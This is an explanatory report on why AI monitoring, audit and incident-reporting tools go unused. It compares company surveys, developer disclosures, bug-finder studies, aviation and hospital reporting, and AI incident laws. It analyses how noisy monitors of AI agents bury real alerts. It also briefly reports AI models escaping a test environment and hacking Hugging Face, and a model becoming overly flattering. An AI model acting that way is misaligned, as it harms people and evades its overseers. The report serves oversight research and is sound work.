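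The complaints figure needs similar care. It counts companies with an internal channel for employees' complaints about AI, and about a quarter of these 68 companies rely on a general whistleblowing line. Many of the companies it leaves out presumably have such a line too but don't mention AI when they describe it. Their employees could still report a problem, though Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that general channels may misclassify or miss harms from AI.

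### What companies say when asked

Surveys can cover practices that companies never publish. Gradient Flow surveyed 351 people online between February and May 2025, and based most of its results on the 316 whose organizations were interested in generative AI. Pacific AI, which paid for the survey, calls itself a "healthcare AI governance company" in its press release, *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), so it benefits if readers conclude that governance is lagging. However, the sample may make governance look more common than it is, because some respondents came through newsletters run by Gradient Flow and Pacific AI, whose readers are probably more interested in the subject than most people.

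In this survey, 75% of organizations had a policy on using AI, 54% had a playbook for responding to AI incidents, and 48% monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, misuse and drift (a gradual change in performance). Only 16% had tools for reporting AI incidents. If the 54% and 16% figures have the same base, at least 38% of organizations had a plan for responding to incidents but no dedicated tool for reporting them. Some of these organizations may use email or the IT help desk, which would be enough if staff know what to report and somebody reads the reports.

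Only 30% of the organizations had put generative AI into production, fewer than the 48% that said they monitored production AI. Presumably the question also covered older systems, such as fraud detection models, or some respondents reported monitoring when they had little to monitor. The 52% that did not report monitoring may not all be neglecting a tool they could use, since some may have had no AI in production. For small firms, Gradient Flow gives a monitoring rate of 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion, so neither figure can be relied on.

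The survey also treats one employee's answer as the answer for a whole company. In the largest firms, 16% of respondents were unsure whether their company developed AI, deployed it or did both, and people who don't know that are unlikely to know which systems have a monitor. Gradient Flow itself warns that yes-or-no questions can't show how thorough a playbook is or how well a company staffs its governance office.

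AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk management software, found less use than Gradient Flow did. Only 28% of organizations in its survey logged how people used AI, 25% documented their models, and 23% enforced access controls. Logs are a basic requirement for checking behaviour afterwards. According to HCAMag's *Few employers have fully implemented AI governance*, 90% of the 412 respondents were confident that they could monitor shadow AI, the tools that employees use without approval. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 62% were confident without having usage logs. They may have monitored use in other ways, such as watching network traffic, but the gap suggests that a company's stated confidence doesn't reliably show what it does.

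The AuditBoard survey supports the premise that suitable tools are available. Fewer than 15% of respondents said that a lack of tools was their main problem, a finding that runs against AuditBoard's commercial interest as a software vendor.

*Lack of governance coordination on AI costing companies*, an article from Accounting Today, brings together several more surveys by firms with products or services to sell. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that offers audits and advice, found that 78% of business leaders were not confident of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. This measures their expectations, so the share that had actually undergone such an audit could be much lower than the remaining 22%. The result on testing plans for when AI goes wrong is more useful, because testing a plan is closer to use than having one. Only one in five organizations had done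 so, although nearly three in four were piloting, scaling or running autonomous AI.

Most company surveys ask managers, who see less of the daily work, but WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, surveyed workers as well. It found that 45% of workers had used unapproved AI tools in the past 30 days, and 36% had used them with confidential data. A monitor on a company's approved systems would miss most of this activity, so a company could truthfully say that it monitors its AI while covering only part of what its staff do. In the same survey, 91% of executives said that frontline workers had enough AI training, but only 29% of those workers agreed.

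### What the leading developers report

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are few enough to examine one by one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, does this twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine developers, using 37 indicators, and seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

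These grades are a poor measure of monitoring. Internal monitoring and control is one of four indicators in the area called existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The other three indicators cover a company's strategy for extreme risks, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Each expert could choose how to weigh the four, so a company with good monitoring but no credible strategy could receive a D+. Some indicators measure cooperation with the Institute's own aims, including whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence for now.

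The answers to that survey are more informative, though only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded. OpenAI wrote that its monitor covers "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and reads the full conversation, including the model's reasoning. Hardly any other source reports coverage, but this answer doesn't show how much of OpenAI's agent activity falls outside standard deployments. Another respondent said that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days and analyzes every interaction for abnormal activity.

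Future of Life Institute staff could not verify such answers and had to assume that the companies told the truth, which makes outside checks important. The index records Anthropic's promise to reach an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development, with central logs that an AI analyzes for problems, but METR's assessment found no monitoring outside Claude Code. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the promise is tied to a threshold for AI that automates research, but counting the promise as use would still be wrong.

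Outside audits are scarce here too. The reviewers concluded that almost no developer obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, which contains its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, but a reviewer noted that the company had no formal audit. OpenAI disclosed that staff across the company had been using the model for some time before outside testers finished their work.

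Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, though Meta and Google DeepMind have shared some details of their arrangements. The better policies offer several reporting channels, including anonymous ones. But even the leading companies score at or near zero on what happens after someone files a report, such as the standards for investigating it. This is the stage at which a report either leads to action or is dropped. The scores rate written policies, so they don't measure how well the companies handle real reports.

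The survey also produced one example of a company acting on a problem it found. OpenAI wrote that in 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that the model had become too flattering. Companies naturally choose examples that worked, so this shows that OpenAI can act on a problem, but not how often it does.

### Coverage and action

The table below sorts the main sources by the furthest stage that each one measures.

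| Source | What it counts | Furthest stage measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Policies, registers and channels that companies disclose | Having a policy or tool |
| AuditBoard | Organizations that say they log AI use | Switching a tool on somewhere |
| Gradient Flow | Organizations that say they monitor AI or have a playbook | Switching a tool on somewhere |
| Deng and colleagues | Studies in which practitioners describe using tools | Using a tool for some of the work |
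| Accounting Today, on Grant Thornton | Organizations that have tested a response plan | Rehearsing action |
| Future of Life Institute | Developers' practices and their own survey answers | Coverage, in a few unverified answers, and one case of action |

These sources can't be combined into a single rate because the surveys asked different people about different things. For example, multiplying the 48% that monitor by the one in five that have tested a plan would not show that about 10% of organizations are protected. Organizations that monitor are also probably more likely than others to have tested a plan.

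The share of organizations with a monitor also doesn't measure the share of AI activity that is monitored. Suppose five of ten companies have a monitor, so a survey would report 50% adoption. If those five run 90% of all the AI activity and monitor all of it, 90% of the activity is monitored. If they run half of the activity and monitor a tenth of it, only 5% is.

Organizations could get most of the missing numbers, on coverage and on what happens to alerts, from their own logs. OpenAI has come closest to publishing such numbers in its account of its coding-agent monitor, which includes how many sessions and alerts there were and who reviewed them. Even the monitoring figures for ordinary companies are getting old. Gradient Flow collected its survey responses in spring 2025, when most of the organizations it surveyed had not yet put any generative AI into production.

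## Are the tools too hard to use or too noisy?

The case for blaming usability is strongest when people want a tool but still avoid it. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers about static analysis tools, which search code for bugs without running it. All 20 thought the tools were worth using, but 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to adjust, 15 that they fitted badly into their work and 14 that they presented their output poorly. In the technology acceptance model's terms, the developers saw the tools as useful but not easy to use.

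Many of the complaints concerned small interruptions. Developers using FindBugs, a popular static analysis tool, had to switch to a separate view in their programming software to see the full list of bugs, and one thought this step alone guaranteed that unmotivated people would never look. Others disliked waiting for a slow tool. Many wanted to set a single warning aside for later, but the tools tended to offer cruder options, such as switching off a filter, and one developer feared forgetting to turn it back on. An engineer could make any of these complaints about an AI monitor.

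The sample is narrow, since 16 of the 20 participants worked at one large company and all had some experience of static analysis. Complaints alone also can't show that fixing the problems would increase use. Testing this means changing how a tool works or how it reaches people, and seeing whether they act on it more often. Facebook did this with one of its own bug finders, but studies of AI tools have mostly asked people what they find difficult.

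### Fairness toolkits and the knowledge they assume

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Lee and Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits and asked practitioners what they needed from them. According to Thirunahari, they found compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, and inadequate documentation and support.

Documentation matters because users must choose between fairness measures that can disagree. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025, the latest by Cinca and others, in which people who wanted to use the toolkits did not understand the difference between two common measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who qualify for that decision, such as applicants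 who would repay a loan.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay. The lender's model approves 54 of those 60 men and 27 of those 30 women, and rejects everyone else. The model meets the equal opportunity standard because it approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants in each group. But it approves 54% of all the men and only 27% of all the women. The women's approval rate is half the men's, and a common rule of thumb treats any ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

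The right comparison for this lender depends on the law and on the lender's goals, so a better-designed screen would not settle it. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review found that practitioners, even those responsible for this work, often lacked the expertise or training they needed. Researchers could describe the same problem as a difficult tool or an untrained user. Interviews of this kind therefore support lack of capacity as an explanation about as well as they support hard-to-use tools.

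Another complaint is that the tools are too general. More than 100 of the studies found guidelines, processes or software too abstract for the work people were doing. Fairness toolkits mostly test a model's finished predictions, although bias can enter much earlier, when people label the data or decide what the model should predict. The toolkits also fit some newer systems badly. A library built to check yes-or-no decisions is little help to a team that needs to know whether a chatbot manipulates its users over a long conversation. Written guidance is also too general. Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organizations still struggled to apply the guidelines published by large technology companies, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

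Toolkit use has grown since 2023 despite these difficulties. Habiba and others (2025) found that practitioners in Germany were customizing explanation software to show the features that mattered to their stakeholders. Some researchers have also begun to design tools with the people who will use them. Wang and others worked with 10 practitioners on Farsight, which helps developers identify possible harms while prototyping with a language model. But only 19 of the 161 studies proposed anything tailored to a particular application, industry or stage of development, so most of the literature describes the problem without proposing a solution.

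### Audit tools that do not exist

In some cases, organizations appear not to use a tool simply because nobody has built it. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 AI audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organizations. They counted documents as well as software as tools, and sorted them by the stage of an audit they support.

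| Stage of an audit | Examples of tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Statements of principle, checklists, documentation templates | 184 |
| Analyzing performance | Tests of accuracy and fairness, explanation software | 116 |
| Discovering harms | Incident databases, rewards for reporting flaws | 43 |
| Collecting data | Software that gathers a system's outputs from outside | 42 |
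| Pressing for change | Legal databases, community organizing tools | 13 |
| Getting access to models and data | Controlled interfaces that the developer provides | 12 |
| Communicating results | Software for visualizing datasets | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools support several stages, and a table in the same paper gives slightly higher counts for most stages. The imbalance is large by either set of counts. Auditors could choose from about 300 tools for setting standards and testing performance, but only 58 for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change. The figure of 300 overstates the supply, because 75 of the tools for setting standards were statements of principle or similar documents.

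Ojewale and colleagues found no tools for managing or cleaning audit data, although one government auditor estimated that working out what the data meant took 90% of the effort. An auditor who publishes findings without a specialized tool for this work has therefore not neglected an available one. Use fails here at the first of the five stages, where somebody has to offer the tool. The gap may have narrowed since 2023, and the search covered mainly English-language tools from Western organizations.

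Auditors had reasons besides inconvenience to avoid existing tools. One, at a startup, was not convinced that some of the methods were valid. Others mentioned poor maintenance or doubted tests that use simulated data. Changing a person's details one at a time can produce combinations that no real user has. The most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. The paper cites research arguing that people easily misuse SHAP's results. About 30% of the performance tools were proprietary, compared with 22% of all tools, and proprietary tools' methods are harder for outsiders to check.

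Many auditors built their own tools, some because the existing ones could not handle data on millions of users. But one internal auditor also valued the influence that came from controlling the testing infrastructure, since others in the organization could not easily get a second opinion elsewhere. A better interface on someone else's tool would not remove that motive. In an earlier survey of 152 auditors, which Ojewale and colleagues cite, 62% used existing tools but only 7% used a standardized framework for the whole audit. Auditors apparently find particular tools useful but still have to work out for themselves how to combine them.

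### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

A monitor has an additional problem because serious misbehaviour is rare. Even if it judges 99% of harmless actions correctly, nearly all its alerts may be false alarms. Suppose a company's AI agents take N actions, of which H are harmful. The monitor flags a share c of the harmful actions and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones:

real alerts = c × H

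false alarms = f × (N − H)

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 9 real alerts and about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alert in about 1,100 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alerts would take about 834 hours, or roughly 21 people working full time for a week.

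The false alarm rate determines nearly all of this workload. Catching every harmful action would add only one alert. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless actions in a million, a rate more than 1,000 times lower than 1%.

One remedy is to put a second filter between the monitor and the staff. If this filter keeps 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's, about 108 alerts remain, and reviewing them takes nine hours. Independence is a strong assumption, because the two might be AI models with similar training, and a harmless action that looks suspicious to one may well look suspicious to the other. The last column of the table shows the result if the filter keeps half of the false alarms for this reason.

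| All figures invented | Monitor alone | Filter with independent mistakes | Filter that keeps half the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.09% | 7.5% | 0.16% |
| Hours of review | 834 | 9 | 417 |

The filter also discards some real alerts, which raises the average number of harmful actions missed from 1 in 10 with the monitor alone to 1.9 in 10. A company should know about these extra misses, but it might reasonably accept them, since staff who face 10,009 alerts would probably miss more through fatigue.

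Real monitors can be much quieter than this one. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised at most one moderate alert for every 10,000 sessions. Reviewing its roughly 1,000 alerts over five months would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, which is manageable for a large company. However, a monitor that misses most of the misbehaviour also raises few alerts, so nobody can tell from the number of alerts whether a quiet monitor is working well or missing problems.

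Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), a paper on ordinary software monitoring, describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlog who could miss a very important signal among noisy ones. They might spend hours on an issue that turned out to be noise, so five minutes per false alarm may be too low an estimate. The volume of signals had grown as the company built more tools and monitoring systems, which suggests that adding a monitor can make the existing ones less useful.

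### One bug finder, delivered in two ways

The best evidence on usability comes from Infer, a static analysis tool that Facebook runs on its mobile apps and servers. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways Facebook delivered Infer's reports to developers.

Facebook's bug-finding tool, Infer, at first ran every night over all of the company's Android code and listed possible bugs. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 of the bugs to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost none of the developers acted on them. The team then ran Infer on each code change when a developer submitted it for review, and had it post its findings as comments alongside those of the human reviewers. Developers fixed over 70% of the bugs it reported this way. Facebook put the figure at around 80% when it released the tool to the public.

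False alarms can't account for much of the difference. The team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false in both periods, so developers had ignored a list that was mostly right. The team gave two other reasons. First, a developer who receives a bug report while working on something else has to stop and recall how the faulty code works, whereas during code review the code is fresh in mind. Second, a bug on the overnight list might be in code that its new owner had never touched, or that somebody wrote before leaving the company, but a comment on a change usually reaches the person who has just introduced the bug. The team also aimed to finish each check within 15 to 20 minutes, because a comment that arrived an hour later might come too late.

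This was not a controlled experiment, because Facebook changed the delivery for everyone, and Distefano and colleagues were assessing their own tool. The bugs also differed. The overnight run covered the entire code, including old bugs that users might never have noticed, while the comments normally covered only bugs that the new change introduced. Developers may have been more willing to fix fresh mistakes however they heard about them. Still, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If each bug on the list had independently had a 70% probability of being fixed, the probability of two or fewer fixes out of 20 would be less than one in ten million.

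A fix rate is also an imperfect measure of success. Facebook counts a report as acted on when a developer changes the code so that the report disappears, but such a change might sometimes leave the danger in place. A lower fix rate doesn't always mean a less valuable tool. Developers fixed only about half of the reports from a newer Infer check for errors that arise when parts of a program run at the same time, but they told the team they appreciated those reports because such errors are hard to track down.

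Facebook's experience with another tool, Zoncolan, suggests that a separate list of alarms can work if the right people read it. Zoncolan searches the code behind Facebook's website for security and privacy flaws. Security engineers get the complete list of alarms, which they can filter by project or type of flaw. Zoncolan's overall action rate was about 80%. The contrast with Infer's list, which product developers had ignored, has as much to do with staffing as with design. Infer's list interrupted the developers' main work, but reviewing alarms was the security engineers' job.

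Facebook also sent Zoncolan's alarms to different readers depending on how reliable they were. The most reliable categories appeared directly as comments on a developer's change. Less certain ones went to the security engineer on call, who decided whether to block the change, and the rest stayed on the complete list. Only about a third of the categories were reliable enough for the checks on new changes. Even so, over six months those checks prevented 211 severe problems, compared with 122 that the security engineers found through the complete list. An AI company could treat its monitor's alerts the same way, keeping the thousands that a second filter removes for investigators to search later.

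As with Infer, alerts could also go to the engineer who started an agent while the agent is still working. The engineer would know the task and could often judge at once whether the agent should be deleting a file. But Infer's reports were right about four times in five, while the monitor in the invented example is right about once in 1,100 alerts. Engineers would soon learn to dismiss such alerts wherever they appeared. Better delivery can probably get people to use an accurate tool they have been ignoring, but a very noisy monitor has to become more accurate first.

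The engineer's incentives also differ from the developer's, because fixing a bug improves the developer's own code, while stopping an agent delays the engineer's own task, possibly to protect somebody else. A company might therefore want a second person to look at serious alerts, as Facebook did with security flaws.

### Easier to use and easier to misread

People can use a tool without understanding it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed and questioned 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two tools that draw charts of how a model uses its inputs. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and data scientists trusted the tools too much. Deng and colleagues report that some used charts they did not fully understand to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model.

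Practitioners have made similar mistakes with fairness toolkits. In a 2022 study that Deng also led, practitioners thought aloud while using the toolkits, and some tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This usually fails because a model can often infer sex from other information, such as occupation. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check whether men and women get different results.

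Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, studied why developers handle algorithmic harms so differently. According to the later review, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant or whether they were appropriate, then picked some to justify the model. Someone who did this for the invented lender could truthfully report that 90% of creditworthy men and women got loans, and leave out the 54% and 27%. A toolkit that computes every metric at once makes this easier because it gives the user more results to choose from.

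Deng and Balayn both helped write the review that reports these two studies, but other teams have found the same pattern in studies published as late as 2025. Kaur et al. (2024) also cite several studies in which people made inaccurate judgements about a model despite the extra information the tools gave them. None of this work establishes that making a tool easier to use causes more misuse. To test that, researchers would have to give one group an easy version of a tool and a similar group a difficult version, then compare their mistakes.

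The risk applies to monitors because reviewers can misread an alert as easily as a chart. At one leading AI developer, reviewers dismissed flags that were correct. In a hypothetical set of 100 alerts about real problems, staff with an awkward interface might open 30 and judge 90% of those correctly. They would catch 27 problems, wrongly dismiss 3 and leave 70 alerts unopened. With an easier interface, they might open 80 but work faster and judge only 60% of those correctly, so they would catch 48 problems and wrongly dismiss 32.

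On these invented figures, the easier interface is clearly worth having because it catches 21 more problems. But it also adds 29 cases in which someone checks a real problem and records that nothing is wrong. Dismissing an alert gives colleagues a reason not to look at it again, whereas an unopened alert stays visible as unfinished work. Counting opened alerts, the usual measure of use, would also exaggerate the improvement, because that count rises by 167% while the number of problems caught rises by only 78%. A company could measure how many problems its staff catch by planting harmful actions among the agents' real actions and counting how many the staff correctly identify.

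## Does distrust stop people from using the tools and reporting incidents?

An accurate and convenient tool can still go unused if people distrust its results or fear what others will do with them. Engineers may doubt a monitor's alerts, or they may believe the alerts but expect a manager to blame them for the behaviour it recorded. The company's lawyers may worry that the record will reach a court, a regulator or a newspaper. A more accurate monitor would ease doubts about the alerts, but it could increase the fear of blame and disclosure because its records would be stronger evidence.

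Doubts about a tool's output are often justified. If only one alert in 1,100 is real, staff should expect any given alert to be false. Some auditors in Ojewale and colleagues' study avoided tools whose methods they doubted, while the data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* trusted their tools too much. These studies give little evidence that people commonly reject trustworthy tools, although reviewers do sometimes dismiss correct alerts.

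Incident reporting is a better test of whether people fear the consequences. Filling in a form takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing, so difficulty and expense can't explain much of the failure to report. Aviation and medicine have used such forms for decades, and their records are more direct evidence than the e-government studies, where the link between trust and use nearly vanished once researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries.

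### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the information only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA, followed in April 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA chose NASA because it recognized that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them.

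Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA a report online or by post. NASA stamps it with the date, and two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organization able to fix it. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. Staff then remove all identifying details and destroy the original report. Reports that the analysts select for fuller study go into a public database.

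The top of the form, called the identification strip, carries the reporter's name and the date stamp. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter and deletes its own copy of that information. The returned strip gives reporters the proof they need that they reported, and NASA can promise confidentiality because it doesn't keep a list of names.

Reporters need that proof because the FAA will not fine them or suspend their certificates if they meet four conditions:

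- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA will not use a qualifying report in disciplinary action, according to NASA (2021). It may still record that a violation took place, but it has to learn of the violation some other way.

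Even a pilot who cares nothing for safety therefore has a reason to report, because a report can protect the pilot from suspension. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out, and the usual penalty is a 60-day suspension. The expected suspension is three days (0.05 × 60) if the pilot stays silent, and zero if the pilot reports and meets the conditions. Reporting does not raise the 5% chance, because NASA does not pass on the pilot's name.

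NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, by which time the total had passed two million. NASA says in a summary of the system that it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, which must have helped. But the growth is an imperfect measure of trust, because electronic submission made reporting easier, airlines' own safety programmes now send reports to NASA automatically, and volume rises and falls with air traffic (reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020). Nobody knows how many reportable events occur, so nobody can calculate what share of them are reported to NASA.

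The insurance also gives people a reason to report trivial events. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, or one for every 278 reports. In the last ten years of that period, it issued one for about every 600. Many of the other reports may still be useful for research, but more reports do not bring proportionally more warnings.

NASA cannot correct the hazards reported to it, but it can show the people who reported them when someone else has. In 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport answered one alert by saying the airport would enlarge and move a painted "X" that was hard to see in bad weather. NASA also prints extracts from reports in a monthly newsletter.

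Air traffic controllers could also use this system, but *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how they reported far more after they got their own voluntary programme. NASA officials also found their reports more candid and detailed. Most US controllers work for the FAA, so their regulator is also their employer. A waiver of fines and suspensions may have done little to reassure a controller who worried about a supervisor. Other things may have changed at the same time, but this before-and-after comparison suggests that protection from a regulator does not automatically remove the fear of management.

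### What hospitals failed to record

Investigators have been able to count unreported events in hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, started from a physician review of medical records. The records came from a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2008. The physicians found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained those events, and received answers about 293 of them.

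All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system. Those systems had captured 40 of the events, or about 14%. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death.

The HHS Office of Inspector General repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and reported the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes the sample.

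| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Captured events that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Investigated events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The 2012 report counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the 2025 report also counted those captured by other kinds of surveillance. In the later sample, hospitals found 54% of the captured events through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. Neither method depends on a nurse or doctor deciding to file a report, so much of the more than twofold increase may not have come from staff being more willing to speak up.

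### Fear, or a narrow idea of harm?

In 2012 administrators at the hospitals judged that staff had not seen 62% of all the harmful events as reportable, which suggests that fear was not the main problem. Some of these events involved no obvious error. Others were expected side effects, did little harm, happened often, or were missing from the hospital's list of events that staff had to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them.

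Staff gave similar explanations in the 2025 review. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, they did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not tell another 20% apart from the patient's illness. They said that reporting was not standard practice for 16% (18% according to Advisory Board) and that their systems should have caught another 8%.

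These answers roughly limit how many of the missed events fear could explain. In 2012, 29% of them (25 ÷ 86) were events that staff should have recognized, so fear would account for less than a third even if it explained every one of those. The nearest equivalent in 2025 is the 8% that hospitals said they should have caught.

The limit depends on the accuracy of the answers, however, and hospitals had reason not to answer candidly. An administrator replying to a federal inspector would rather write that staff misunderstood the rules than that they hid a mistake. The administrators were also guessing at other people's motives in 2012, about two years after the event. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that hospitals might have withheld some records because they worried about confidentiality and legal liability.

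The types of events that staff reported are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's account of their motives. Staff reported every patient fall in the 2012 sample but only 1 of 17 events connected with catheters, such as infections. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, and everyone recognizes one, whereas an infection that develops over several days looks like part of an illness. Frightened staff should have been tempted to hide the falls, because a fall is sudden, visible and embarrassing. The inspectors also found no significant difference between the reporting rates for lasting and temporary harm, although lasting harm presumably carries a greater risk of blame.

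Fear surely keeps some people from speaking up. OR Manager (2025), a publication for operating room managers, lists a lack of psychological safety (confidence that one can speak openly without punishment) among the causes of underreporting. But a narrow idea of what counts as harm fits the hospital evidence much better than widespread concealment does.

People may also distrust a reporting system because they believe speaking up is safe but pointless. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) calls this belief futility and, following the researcher Ethan Burris, distinguishes it from fear. Mark Graban, who wrote the post and is selling a book on the subject, reads the 2025 results as closer to futility. Hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspectors had enough information, which might lead staff to see reporting as pointless,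 but the hospitals' answers don't show that staff had given up.

Another reason the results from aviation and hospitals differ is that protection from punishment helps people who already know they have something to report. Pilots who leave an assigned altitude know they have broken a definite rule, but nurses who see an infection have to decide whether it came from the disease or the care.

Organizations, like their staff, can fail to report incidents. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked at 94 events that were already in the hospitals' own systems, where managers could have known about them. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported 5. The numbers are small, and the hospitals may have misread the rules, but fear of outsiders could influence an organization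 more than fear of management influences its staff.

### Which AI incidents developers have to report

Several laws now require, or soon will require, AI developers to tell an authority about serious incidents. The table gives the main duties.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
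| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above the same threshold | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants | National authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases |

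Under both state laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, the initial report is short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report too. Illinois has also enacted incident-reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

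The state laws apply only to "critical safety incidents", and few events qualify. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives New York's definition, which is close to California's. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage.

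An agent that breaks into a computer system and copies files would usually fall outside this definition. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. The reporting duty does not cover models trained with fewer operations, and California only encourages their developers to report.

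EU law has different gaps. Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the main model in the breach was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. Article 73 covers finished systems in listed high-risk uses, so an agent that a developer is testing in-house would normally fall outside it too. The EU has also postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems.

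A narrow legal definition can also affect what staff notice. Some of the hospitals in the 2025 review tracked only events that caused serious injury or death, or that appeared on an official list, and missed much of the rest. An AI company that built its internal form around the legal definition could make the same mistake. An engineer who saw an agent get around a restriction without hurting anyone might reasonably conclude there was nothing to report.

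### Reporting to the authority that can punish

California and New York handle fear of punishment differently from aviation. California keeps reports confidential by exempting them from its public records law, but it offers no waiver of penalties like the FAA's. Its Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. The Attorney General may also send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government. In New York, the office that receives the reports can share them with the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law. The FAA brought in NASA to keep receiving reports separate from enforcement.

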